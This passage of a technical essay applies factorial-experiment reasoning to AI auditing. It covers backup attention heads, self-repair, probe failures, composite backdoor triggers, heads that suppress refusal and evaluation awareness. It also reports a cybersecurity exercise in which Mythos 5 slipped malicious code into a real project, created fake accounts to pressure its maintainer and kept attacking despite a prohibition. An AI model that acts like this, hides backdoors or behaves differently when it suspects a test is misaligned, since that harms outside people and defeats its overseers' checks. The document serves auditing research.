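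They also tested completeness by cutting each circuit out of the network, which should stop the network from doing the task if the circuit contains every relevant path. Circuits found with both tests (combined circuits) did more damage when removed than noising-only circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, and were more repeatable. On the indirect-object task with 5,000 edges, two noising-only circuits from different random seeds differed by about 127 more edges than two combined circuits when both kinds were found with ACDC. The gap was about 510 edges with EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep.

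The more common test of a circuit is whether it can reproduce the model's answers by itself. On this test, the combined circuits did about as well as the noising-only ones. A circuit can therefore pass this test without including a backup path, which is a serious omission if the goal is to disable a behavior.

These results don't show how common backups are, because the proportions depend on the method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive edges. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning also found few AND edges. The sorting rule also affects the counts. Chen and colleagues keep the noising and denoising circuits about equal in size, since otherwise additive edges end up in the wrong group. But if the two circuits are exactly equal in size, the number of edges found only in one must equal the number found only in the other, in any network.

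### XOR and masking gates

The scheme has no XOR or masking gate, but the truth tables show where the inputs to such gates would end up. Each entry below is the change in a gate's output, and "present" means clean.

| Gate | Corrupt one input in the clean run | Restore one input in the corrupted run | Corrupt both inputs | Group assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | 0 | −1 | AND |
| OR | 0 | +1 | −1 | OR |
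| Additive | −1 | +1 | −2 | additive |
| XOR | +1 | +1 | 0 | additive |
| A unless B | A: 0, B: +1 | A: +1, B: 0 | 0 | A as OR, B as AND |

Both tests detect an XOR input, so it ends up in the same group as the additive edges. The direction of the change would distinguish them, since corrupting and restoring an additive input move the output in opposite directions, but both move it the same way for an XOR input. A distance such as KL divergence discards that direction. Corrupting both inputs also distinguishes them, because an XOR then returns to its original output. The pair removals suggest that most edges in the additive group are additive, but the group could still contain inputs to a few XOR gates. Researchers could look for these by finding pairs of edges in the group whose joint removal has less effect than removing either one alone.

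Such a search might still find little because of how researchers choose their prompts. If both inputs of an XOR gate change between the clean and corrupted prompts, its output stays the same, so it contributes nothing to the difference in the model's output that the researcher is trying to explain.

When one component masks another, the suppressed component looks like part of an OR gate and the suppressor looks like part of an AND gate, so the sorting hides the relationship between them.

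### Backup heads and self-repair

Chen and colleagues found that the OR gates in the indirect-object circuit almost always combine components with the same function. This agrees with earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who in 2022 identified "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name into the answer. When they ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backups, began copying the name. They suspected that the backups formed because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

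McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. They ablated each layer on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete plays, and compared the drop in the answer's logit with the layer's *direct effect*, the amount its own output adds to that logit. For attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost direct effect. Ablating a layer that directly adds 1 logit would therefore lower the answer's logit by only about 0.3.

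McGrath and colleagues found two reasons for this. After the ablation, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more, acting as a backup in a way that resembles an OR gate. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less once the ablation had weakened that answer, which is closer to masking.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate the masking case with a component P that adds 1 logit and a later component N that cancels 0.7 of it. If N does nothing without P, the full table is:

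| | N ablated | N intact |
|---|---|---|
| P ablated | 0 | 0 |
| P intact | 1 | 0.3 |

Ablating P causes a drop of only 0.3, although its main effect is 0.65 and no backup component has taken over. If N canceled P completely, ablating P would change nothing, but ablating N would reveal P's full effect. With a backup, ablating either component alone changes nothing, so a researcher has to ablate both to see an effect.

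Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text in several model families. Repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied so much from word to word that ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction. They also found that the heads known as backups copy names in other texts even without any ablation, so "backup" describes their role in one task.

Part of the repair they measured comes from rescaling rather than from a compensating component. Before computing the logits, the network divides the running total by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies everything that remains. If the correct word has a logit of 15, amplifying it by 2% adds 0.3, enough to hide the loss of a head with a direct effect of 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly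 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they caution against treating the figure as precise. They suggest holding the divisor fixed or avoiding replacing outputs with zeros, because zeros can change the total's size the most.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the repair comes from real backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition behind apparent self-repair already exists in the intact model. In the indirect-object circuit, all seven heads that followed its proposed rule were counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds a larger role for later heads that increase their contributions. When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, these increases supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of total repair. Rescaling never supplied more than 0.21, so at least 0.25 came from suppressive components subtracting less.

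Rushing and Nanda point out that incomplete repair is less of a problem for a researcher looking for the main parts of a circuit, because a few components matter far more than the rest and stand out even when repair hides much of their effect. This is much less reassuring for an auditor who wants to rule out any route to a dangerous behavior.

### Refusal and other safety-related behavior

There is less evidence about components tied to safety. According to *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), no single attention head is necessary for refusal in one small Qwen model. Backup components could explain this, but so could many heads that each contribute a little.

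*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows how to tell these explanations apart in models that answer questions about images. It used pictures that conflict with common knowledge and identified heads that promote the common-knowledge answer. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL, removing 21 such heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one of them alone did not change the answer. In PaliGemma, with 3 billion parameters, the share was 35.3%. Removing heads one at a time still lowered the margin in favor of the common-knowledge answer by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. The heads contributed individually, but removing one often didn't lower the margin enough to change the answer. Recording only the final answers would have made the heads look completely redundant.

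Claims about backups also need checking against the effect of ablating the components together. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied heads associated with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and describes them as backups that can replace one another. For one pair, the KL divergences from ablating each head separately add up to 0.019, but ablating both produced only 0.004. If the two heads were backups for each other, ablating either one alone would have almost no effect and ablating both would have a large one.

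At least one of those heads must have had a separate effect of 0.0095 or more, so ablating the other head as well undid over half of that effect. An XOR could cause this, but so could two additive heads that push the output in opposite directions. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift. If one ablation shifts the output by 1 unit and the other by −0.5, the separate divergences are proportional to 1 and 0.25, and the joint divergence to 0.25. Even without any interaction, the joint divergence is then 20% of the sum of the separate ones, close to the 23.5% that the study reports for this pair. Measuring the logit of the sycophantic answer would preserve the direction of each shift and distinguish between the two explanations.

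Masking also occurs in safety behavior. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal. Ablating 3% of them reduced the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%. The components that support refusal were evidently still present. While the suppressing heads were active, a test that ablated only the supporting components could have underestimated their importance.

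Developers may also create backups on purpose. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes disabling the refusal mechanisms already found in a model, training it to refuse without them, and repeating the process. If the method works, no single ablation will stop the model from refusing. The same procedure could give an unwanted behavior several independent mechanisms.

### Removing many heads at once

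A researcher can look for backup heads by removing random sets of heads, without guessing which ones belong together. Butler and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using ProxySPEX, their tree-based search. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They studied three groups of three layers, from the beginning, middle and end of the model, so each experiment had 96 heads as factors.

For each group, they tested 5,000 random subsets of heads on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. On average they removed half of the group's 96 heads, as in a balanced experiment. Most of the model stayed intact, because 48 heads are under 5% of its 1,024 and the other 29 layers were untouched.

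Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in deeper layers, and those between heads in the same layer grew the most. Butler and colleagues used the fitted model, including its interactions, to decide which heads to keep, then tested the reduced networks on the other 111 questions. These networks were more accurate than those chosen by main effects alone or the best of 5,000 random subsets.

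The increase within layers is unexpected if later layers do most of the repair, since that would produce interactions between layers. Only 1,488 of the 4,560 pairs are in the same layer, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the increase either. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and can't respond to one another's output, so their interactions must arise later in the network or from the experimental procedure.

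The procedure itself creates some interactions. After removing heads from a layer, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining output to compensate, doubling it if half of the heads were gone, so each head's contribution depended on how many others remained in its layer. Because they used the same scaling at every depth, the scaling alone doesn't explain the increase with depth. Repeating the experiment without the scaling would show how much of the increase comes from the model. The experiment also can't show how often heads have parentless interactions, because the tree-based search relies on parents to find interactions.

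### XOR features and linear probes

Researchers also study what a network's internal values, or *activations*, reveal about its input. A *linear probe* is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. A safety team might train one to detect whether a model represents a statement as true.

Suppose the activations record features A and B along two separate directions. The four combinations form the corners of a parallelogram. A straight line can separate one corner from the other three, so a linear probe can read A AND B or A OR B. But A XOR B is true at two opposite corners, which no straight line can separate from the other two, so a linear probe can't read it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes an artificial test in which a linear probe for XOR was right 50.1% of the time, while a probe that could also use squares and products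 was always right.

As *Compressed Computation* (2025) recounts, Marks observed in 2024 that many real language models have directions from which a linear probe can read the XOR of two features. One example uses statements about cities that begin with "Alice:" or "Bob:", some of which contain "not". In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a linear probe can detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present, although the model has no obvious use for that information. When the model's weights are shuffled, a probe does no better than 75%, the accuracy it would get by reading OR, so training seems to produce the XOR direction.

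The finding is less strange if we treat the activations as the response in a factorial experiment. With A and B coded as −1 or +1, the average activations are

**x** = **m** + *a***u** + *b***v** + *ab***w**

where **m**, **u**, **v** and **w** are lists of numbers, one for each activation. The interaction is **w**, and a linear probe can read the XOR if **w** points outside the plane of **u** and **v** and is large enough relative to the noise. With 5,120 activations per word, even a slight interaction spread across many of them may be enough. It could arise if, for example, some of the same heads carry both features and represent A slightly differently when B is present.

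Heredity holds for these activations because A and B both have main effects, **u** and **v**. In the city statements, the two plain features are among the three directions with the most variation, while their XOR appears only from about the sixth direction onward. *Compressed Computation* finds something similar in a small artificial network, where reading an XOR requires larger weights than reading a plain feature. The sum of squared weights, calculated from the values the paper lists for four groups of neurons, is about 5.8 times as large for the XOR. Probe training usually penalizes this sum, so it favors the plain feature.

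*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also tested two small Pythia language models and found that XOR required products of features. But the XOR probe in that test received only the scores of separate probes for A and B, and those scores may leave out **w**. The result therefore doesn't contradict what Marks observed.

Some tools for listing a network's features build in a restriction similar to heredity. A *sparse autoencoder* describes activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds terms for pairs and triples of features, built from the same projection as the single-feature terms, so a feature absent from that projection can't take part in an interaction. Sharing the projection makes the terms easier to interpret, but it also means the tool can't provide independent evidence that interactions have parents.

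### Why a probe can fail in a new context

XOR directions can mislead a safety team that trains a probe in only one context. Suppose A is whether a statement is true, B is whether it contains a negation, and no training statement contains one. Then *b* = −1 throughout, so *ab* = −*a*. The truth feature and the XOR are aliases, as in a reduced factorial design, and the probe will use both. On negated statements, *ab* = +*a*, so the XOR and truth parts of the probe push its output in opposite directions.

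The damage depends on the size of the XOR direction. The table assumes that the directions are perpendicular and equally noisy, and that the probe weights each direction by its strength and is 99% accurate on the training context.

| Size of the XOR direction relative to the truth direction | Accuracy in the new context |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 0.75 | 74% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 30% |

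More data of the same kind wouldn't help, as with any aliased effects, so the team has to include negated statements. In Llama 2, a truth probe trained on statements labeled "Alice" worked on those labeled "Bob", but probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones. So a probe that still works after one change of context may fail after another.

### XORs that drive behavior

A probe can detect an XOR that the network never uses. The XOR of "Alice" and "not", for example, may be a by-product that no later layer depends on. An XOR affects behavior only if a later part of the network responds to **w**. A researcher can test this by changing the activations along **w**, leaving **u** and **v** alone, and checking whether the output changes. The researcher can also write prompts with all four combinations of A and B and calculate their interaction in the network's behavior.

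Heredity can hold in a network's activations but fail in its behavior. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only when its activations along **w** indicate that exactly one of A and B is present. Both features have clear main effects on the activations but none on the rate of dangerous advice. Strong heredity in a network's activations is therefore no evidence of even weak heredity in its behavior.

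A direction like **w** could also make such behavior easier to train. If an XOR is already available along one direction, a later layer can learn to respond to it as a single feature, so fine-tuning would not have to construct the XOR from two inputs that each look useless on their own.

### Interpreting a null result

If an auditor ablates one head and the rate of deceptive answers stays the same, the head wasn't necessary for that rate on those prompts, within the noise of the test. The head is also unlikely to be part of an AND gate, to make a sizeable additive contribution, or to form an XOR with a partner that stayed the same, since ablating it would then have changed the rate. Several other explanations remain, and each needs a different follow-up.

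| Why nothing changed | Test that would show it |
|---|---|
| Another head took over | Ablate both heads together |
| A later component was canceling the head | Ablate that component, or measure the head's direct effect |
| The change didn't cross a threshold | Measure log-odds instead of final answers |
| Rescaling hid the loss | Hold the divisor fixed |
| The prompts didn't involve the head | Test prompts from other contexts |

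If a head has two backups, ablating pairs of heads won't reveal them. Finding them requires ablating three heads at once, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 487,344 sets of three. Denoising avoids this search when the heads form a simple OR gate, since restoring any one of them brings the behavior back.

But denoising fails if the behavior also depends on another component. Both one-at-a-time tests can then miss a component, as with the behavior that needed two of three factors. If the behavior requires head C and at least one of heads A and B, noising misses A because B is still there, and denoising misses A because C is missing. The same is true of B. Chen and colleagues avoid this case in their proofs by assuming that each gate connects directly to the output. In a balanced experiment on the three heads, A and B each have a main effect of 0.25, so an auditor who screened by main effects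 would keep both.

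## Behaviors that depend on combined triggers or suppressing cues

Auditors find the same kinds of gate when they test a whole model instead of its heads. Some models are deliberately trained to misbehave only when several cues appear together, and others may behave well whenever they detect signs of a test. Both behaviors should obey heredity in a balanced experiment, because AND, OR and masking all do, but an auditor can still miss them.

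### Triggers with several parts

A *backdoor* is a behavior that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a chosen *trigger*. *LoRAScan* (2026), which presents a method for detecting backdoors, describes several kinds. A multi-trigger backdoor activates when any one of several triggers is present (an OR pattern). A composite backdoor activates only when all of its cues, spread over different parts of the prompt, are present (an AND pattern), so an incomplete set of cues looks harmless. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) contrasts this with earlier attacks that combined several common words in one sentence, and found those attacks not stealthy enough.

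Suppose a behavior never occurs when cues A and B are both absent and always occurs when both are present. Then both parents, the main effects of A and B, are at least as large as the interaction, so strong heredity holds however often each cue works alone. Adding A without B can't lower the rate, because the rate starts at zero. Adding A when B is present can't lower it either, because the rate ends at 100%. A's main effect is the average of these two changes, and the interaction is half their difference. The average of two numbers that are zero or more is never smaller than half their difference, so A's main effect is at least as large as the interaction. The same argument applies to B.

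If the two cues work equally well alone, the main effects don't depend on the partial rate at all:

| Rate with one cue | Main effect of each cue | Interaction | Effect of adding one cue to an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (AND) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 50% (additive) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% (OR) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

When a partial trigger sometimes works, parent effects become visible under baseline coding, where a strict AND has none. A balanced experiment would show parent effects even for a strict AND.

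Real triggers come close to these conditions. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studied agents with a backdoor that leaks private data. The complete trigger worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration, while two-word triggers falsely activated on only 0.2% to 0.3% of ordinary queries. At those rates, a cue could lower the activation rate by at most six percentage points when the other cue is present, so its main effect could be at most 0.06 smaller than the interaction.

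With three cues, a trigger that never fires with no cues and always fires with all three can have zero main effects, but only if it also fires whenever exactly one cue is present. A tester who added single cues to an empty prompt would notice that immediately. With five cues, all the main effects can be zero even though no cue triggers the behavior on its own. This happens if the model misbehaves with all five cues, half of the time with exactly two, and never otherwise. There is no obvious reason to train such a pattern, and networks have trouble learning functions without lower-order terms to build on.

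Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a trigger that no feasible number of queries would reveal, so no test of the model's outputs could find a parent effect.

### When part of a trigger is enough

A balanced experiment puts each cue in half of the prompts, so the tester must already have the cues on the list. Ordinary prompts rarely contain these cues. Suppose the model misbehaves exactly when a prompt contains both A and B, and one ordinary prompt in 1,000 contains B. Adding A to ordinary prompts then raises the rate of misbehavior by 0.001. Heredity holds because A has a main effect, but screening can still miss it, since a tester would need about 3,000 prompts containing A for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

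Testers benefit greatly when part of a trigger can activate the behavior. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) planted a three-word trigger in a model that judged the sentiment of text. The whole phrase worked 99.23% of the time, and one of its words alone worked 20.94% of the time. The rate dropped wherever the trigger appeared in the text, and keeping more of the words could raise it. At 21%, a tester who happened to try that one word would need only 13 prompts containing it for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

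These two rates are almost enough to classify the behavior. Treat that one word as A and the other two words as B. Two of the four cells are missing, the rate for B alone and the rate with no trigger. Whatever the rate for B alone, A's main effect is at least

½ × [(0.9923 − 1) + (0.2094 − rate with no trigger)]

which is above zero as long as the rate with no trigger is below 20%. That rate should be close to the classifier's ordinary error rate, presumably a few percent. B's main effect is larger still, at least 0.29 under the same condition. The published rates therefore fit strong heredity, although the interaction itself could be anything from clearly positive to slightly negative.

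It is less clear how far this result generalizes. The 21% figure comes from one word, one phrase and one task, and composite triggers are designed so that incomplete sets of cues don't work. *A Study of Backdoors* also notes a difference from image classifiers, where partial triggers have been quite effective. I would not assume that part of a trigger can activate the behavior in a chatbot just because it did here.

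The low false-activation rates for the data-leaking agents don't show whether one cue alone can trigger a leak either, because ordinary queries seldom contain any of the cues. If one query in 100 contained a single cue, that cue could trigger a leak 30% of the time and still add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate. To measure partial activation, a tester has to write queries that contain one cue but not the other.

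Searching for single cues also takes many queries when the tester has no candidate words. Trying each of 50,000 words in 13 prompts takes 650,000 queries. Testing every pair would take far more, since the same words form 1.25 billion pairs. Searching word by word is therefore a feasible way to find a two-word trigger if either word has some effect alone, but it would fail if the behavior appears only when both words are present.

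A model's weights may contain traces of a trigger that its behavior doesn't show. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested a rule for recovering planted phrases from a fine-tuned model's weights without knowing them in advance. The rule returned one token per model. That token belonged to the trigger in all six designs under two of the three reference comparisons, and in four designs under the third. The designs differ only in their phrases, and the model has only 360 million parameters. Still, a correct token gives a tester a factor worth keeping, regardless of its main effect on behavior.

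Internal measurements can mislead too. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that switches the model's output from English to French. Linear probes for language classified the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers. An auditor who used those probes as the response variable would have missed the phrase's effect on the output.

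### Misalignment confined to one context

A trigger can be an ordinary feature of the situation. *LoRAScan* describes earlier work on models that misbehave only when the prompt states a certain year, a behavior that can persist through later safety training. A tester can't find this behavior with any analysis if all the test prompts state the same year.

The misbehavior may also spread to topics that the training didn't target. *Language-Switching Triggers* cites Chua and colleagues (2025) and Betley and colleagues (2026) as evidence that harmful triggers can degrade a model's behavior beyond the intended output. In this case, the two factors are the trigger and the topic. For example, a model might never misbehave without the trigger, but with it misbehave in 90% of answers on the trained topic and 20% of answers on other topics.

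| | Other topics | Trained topic |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger | 20% | 90% |

The trigger's main effect is 0.55, and the topic's main effect and the interaction are both 0.35. The last two are equal whenever the misalignment rate is zero on all prompts without the trigger, so misalignment that appears only with the trigger always satisfies strong heredity. If misalignment also appears without the trigger, an auditor needs all four rates.

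### Suspicion of a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, could work as a suppressing cue. The pattern would be "A unless B", where A is a condition that tempts the model to misbehave and B is the suspicion. Suppose the condition raises misbehavior from 0% to 50% in a model that suspects nothing and has no effect in one that suspects a test. With suspicion in half of the runs, the condition has an average effect of 0.25 and is easy to detect. The picture changes when nearly every run includes suspicion:

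| Share of runs with suspicion | Average effect of the condition | Runs needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.49 | about 24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | about 55 |
| 96% | 0.02 | about 780 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

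When suspicion is present in every run, the condition's main effect and its interaction with suspicion are aliases, and the tester sees only their sum, 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. When suspicion is present in 96% of runs, the aliasing is almost complete, because 1,000 runs would include only about 40 without suspicion, 20 for each setting of the condition. Estimating the interaction then takes about 6.5 times as many runs as it would if suspicion were present in half of them.

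A second problem is that the model produced the suspicion and the experimenters didn't set it, so it isn't a factor in the sense of a designed experiment. More runs wouldn't fix this. The 40 runs without suspicion may be the ones with the most realistic or least tempting scenarios, which could explain any difference in behavior.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a related complaint about the published tests of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools to score audit transcripts for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The share of transcripts that met this standard was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behavior, in either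 direction or size. A score of this kind can't replace the missing cell, the rate of misbehavior in the same scenarios with the suspicion removed.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines a model as evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on anything correlated with the test, including regularities in how testers write prompts. The dependence may be strategic, or it may be overfitting, with no intent to pass. Either way, two models can behave identically in every test but differently in use, and a finite set of tests can't tell them apart. Distinguishing strategy from overfitting still has some practical value for an auditor, since more varied prompts should help with overfitting but may not help with a strategic model.

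This uncertainty already limits what testers conclude. In April 2026, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but said it couldn't rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed their behavior. The problem extends to Chinese models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them.

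### Telling a model that its target is real

Experimenters can change what a model has been told about its situation, and AISI did this after an incident in July 2026. In a cybersecurity exercise with live internet access, Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and had created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In its reasoning, it had described the people it targeted as part of the simulation.

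In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack from the moment before the model submitted the code, with a simulated internet. At that point the model was relying on a written summary of its earlier work. They prepared 16 edits to this summary, stating for example that the account existed before the exercise, that the connection was to the live internet, or that an attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays with each even number of edits from 0 to 16, choosing the edits at random, so each edit appeared in about half of the 225 replays.

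The edits did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place, the model continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. An auditor who screened the edits by interviewing the model would therefore have expected them to stop the attack.

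The edits could still have had an effect that the ceiling hid. If they had lowered the true attack rate from 99.9% to 95%, they would have cut the odds of attack by a factor of about 50, but there would still be a 28% chance of seeing an attack in all 25 runs. When every run gives the same result, no analysis can estimate the interactions among the edits. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same replays on nine other models, and across all ten the attack continued in 42% of runs. For models with intermediate rates, the existing runs could give rough estimates of which edits matter.

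They then added a section to the summary that explicitly forbade the attack, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

| | No prohibition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | about the same as with 16 | not reported |
| All 16 edits | 25 of 25 | 3 of 25 |

Without the missing cell, the prohibition alone, we can't tell whether the edits contributed anything. If the prohibition alone would also have cut the rate to 12%, the edits contributed nothing. If it would have done nothing alone, both were needed to stop the attack, and each has a main effect of −0.44, with an interaction of the same size. Strong heredity holds in both cases and everywhere between them, but in the second case a tester who dropped the edits because they had no effect alone would have discarded a necessary part of the safeguard. The first case seems more likely to me because the prohibition repeats that the accounts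 are real and out of scope.

The original summary used words such as "persona" for the people under attack, but the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones in every one of these replays. The replays therefore can't show whether the original wording contributed to the attack, alone or in combination with something else. Every replay also started in the middle of an attack, which may be one reason the rate was so much higher than nine in 43.

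### Barriers and two kinds of suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises to measure how often models attack outsiders when they are not placed in the middle of an attack. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
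| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

The two zeros probably have different causes. For GPT-5.5, the suppressing cue may be a practical barrier, such as a blocked account registration. While that barrier is in place, changing other factors can't change the rate, so they all appear to have no effect. Lowering the barrier would show which of them matter.

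For Opus 5.5, the suppressing cue may be suspicion. The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5 and reasoned much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at detecting tests. In factorial terms, suspicion is aliased with the model. Mythos 5 hardly helps to separate these explanations, because it raised the possibility of an alignment test in only two of the 100 runs with full reasoning. That figure depends on the measure, since Mythos 5 identified an alignment test in 45% of answers when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for.

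A model may be more likely to attack if it suspects a simulation, because it thinks its target is fictional, and less likely if it suspects an alignment test, because it thinks someone is checking its conduct. Suppose a model attacks in 30% of runs when it suspects nothing, 60% when it suspects a simulation and 0% when it suspects an alignment test. If the two suspicions are equally common, a tester who records only whether the model suspected "a test" will find a 30% attack rate with or without suspicion and conclude that awareness has no effect.

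For example, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true, and it attacked in 32%. It believed the results in too few runs to tell whether believing them would make it attack less often.

### Classifying the behaviors

The table below applies the balanced definition of heredity to these behaviors and to two results from the prompt experiment by An and colleagues. The middle column shows what a tester would see after adding each cue alone to a prompt that has none.

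| Behavior | Pattern | One cue added alone | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite trigger with two cues | AND | no effect | strong heredity |
| Several triggers, each sufficient | OR | full effect | strong heredity |
| Three-word phrase that partly works when shortened | between AND and OR | 21% for one word | strong heredity, if the rate with no trigger is below 20% |
| Misalignment that never appears outside one context | trigger raises the rate, topic changes by how much | depends on the topic | strong heredity |
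| Edits and prohibition in the Mythos 5 replays | prohibition alone, or AND | edits: no effect; prohibition: not reported | strong heredity, or no interaction |
| Reality denial and the system prompt in Gemini 2.5 Pro | effect reverses | raises deference under the accuracy prompt | weak heredity |
| Personal derogation and the system prompt in Qwen3-Max | effect reverses | slightly raises deference under the accuracy prompt | parentless, though more data would probably reveal a parent |
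| Trigger hidden by cryptography | no feasible test finds it | no effect | parentless in practice |
| Temptation that works unless the model suspects a test | masking, if the hypothesis is right | no effect if suspicion is always present | not determinable from published cells |
| Damage that spreads to prompts without the trigger | unknown | unknown | not determinable from published cells |
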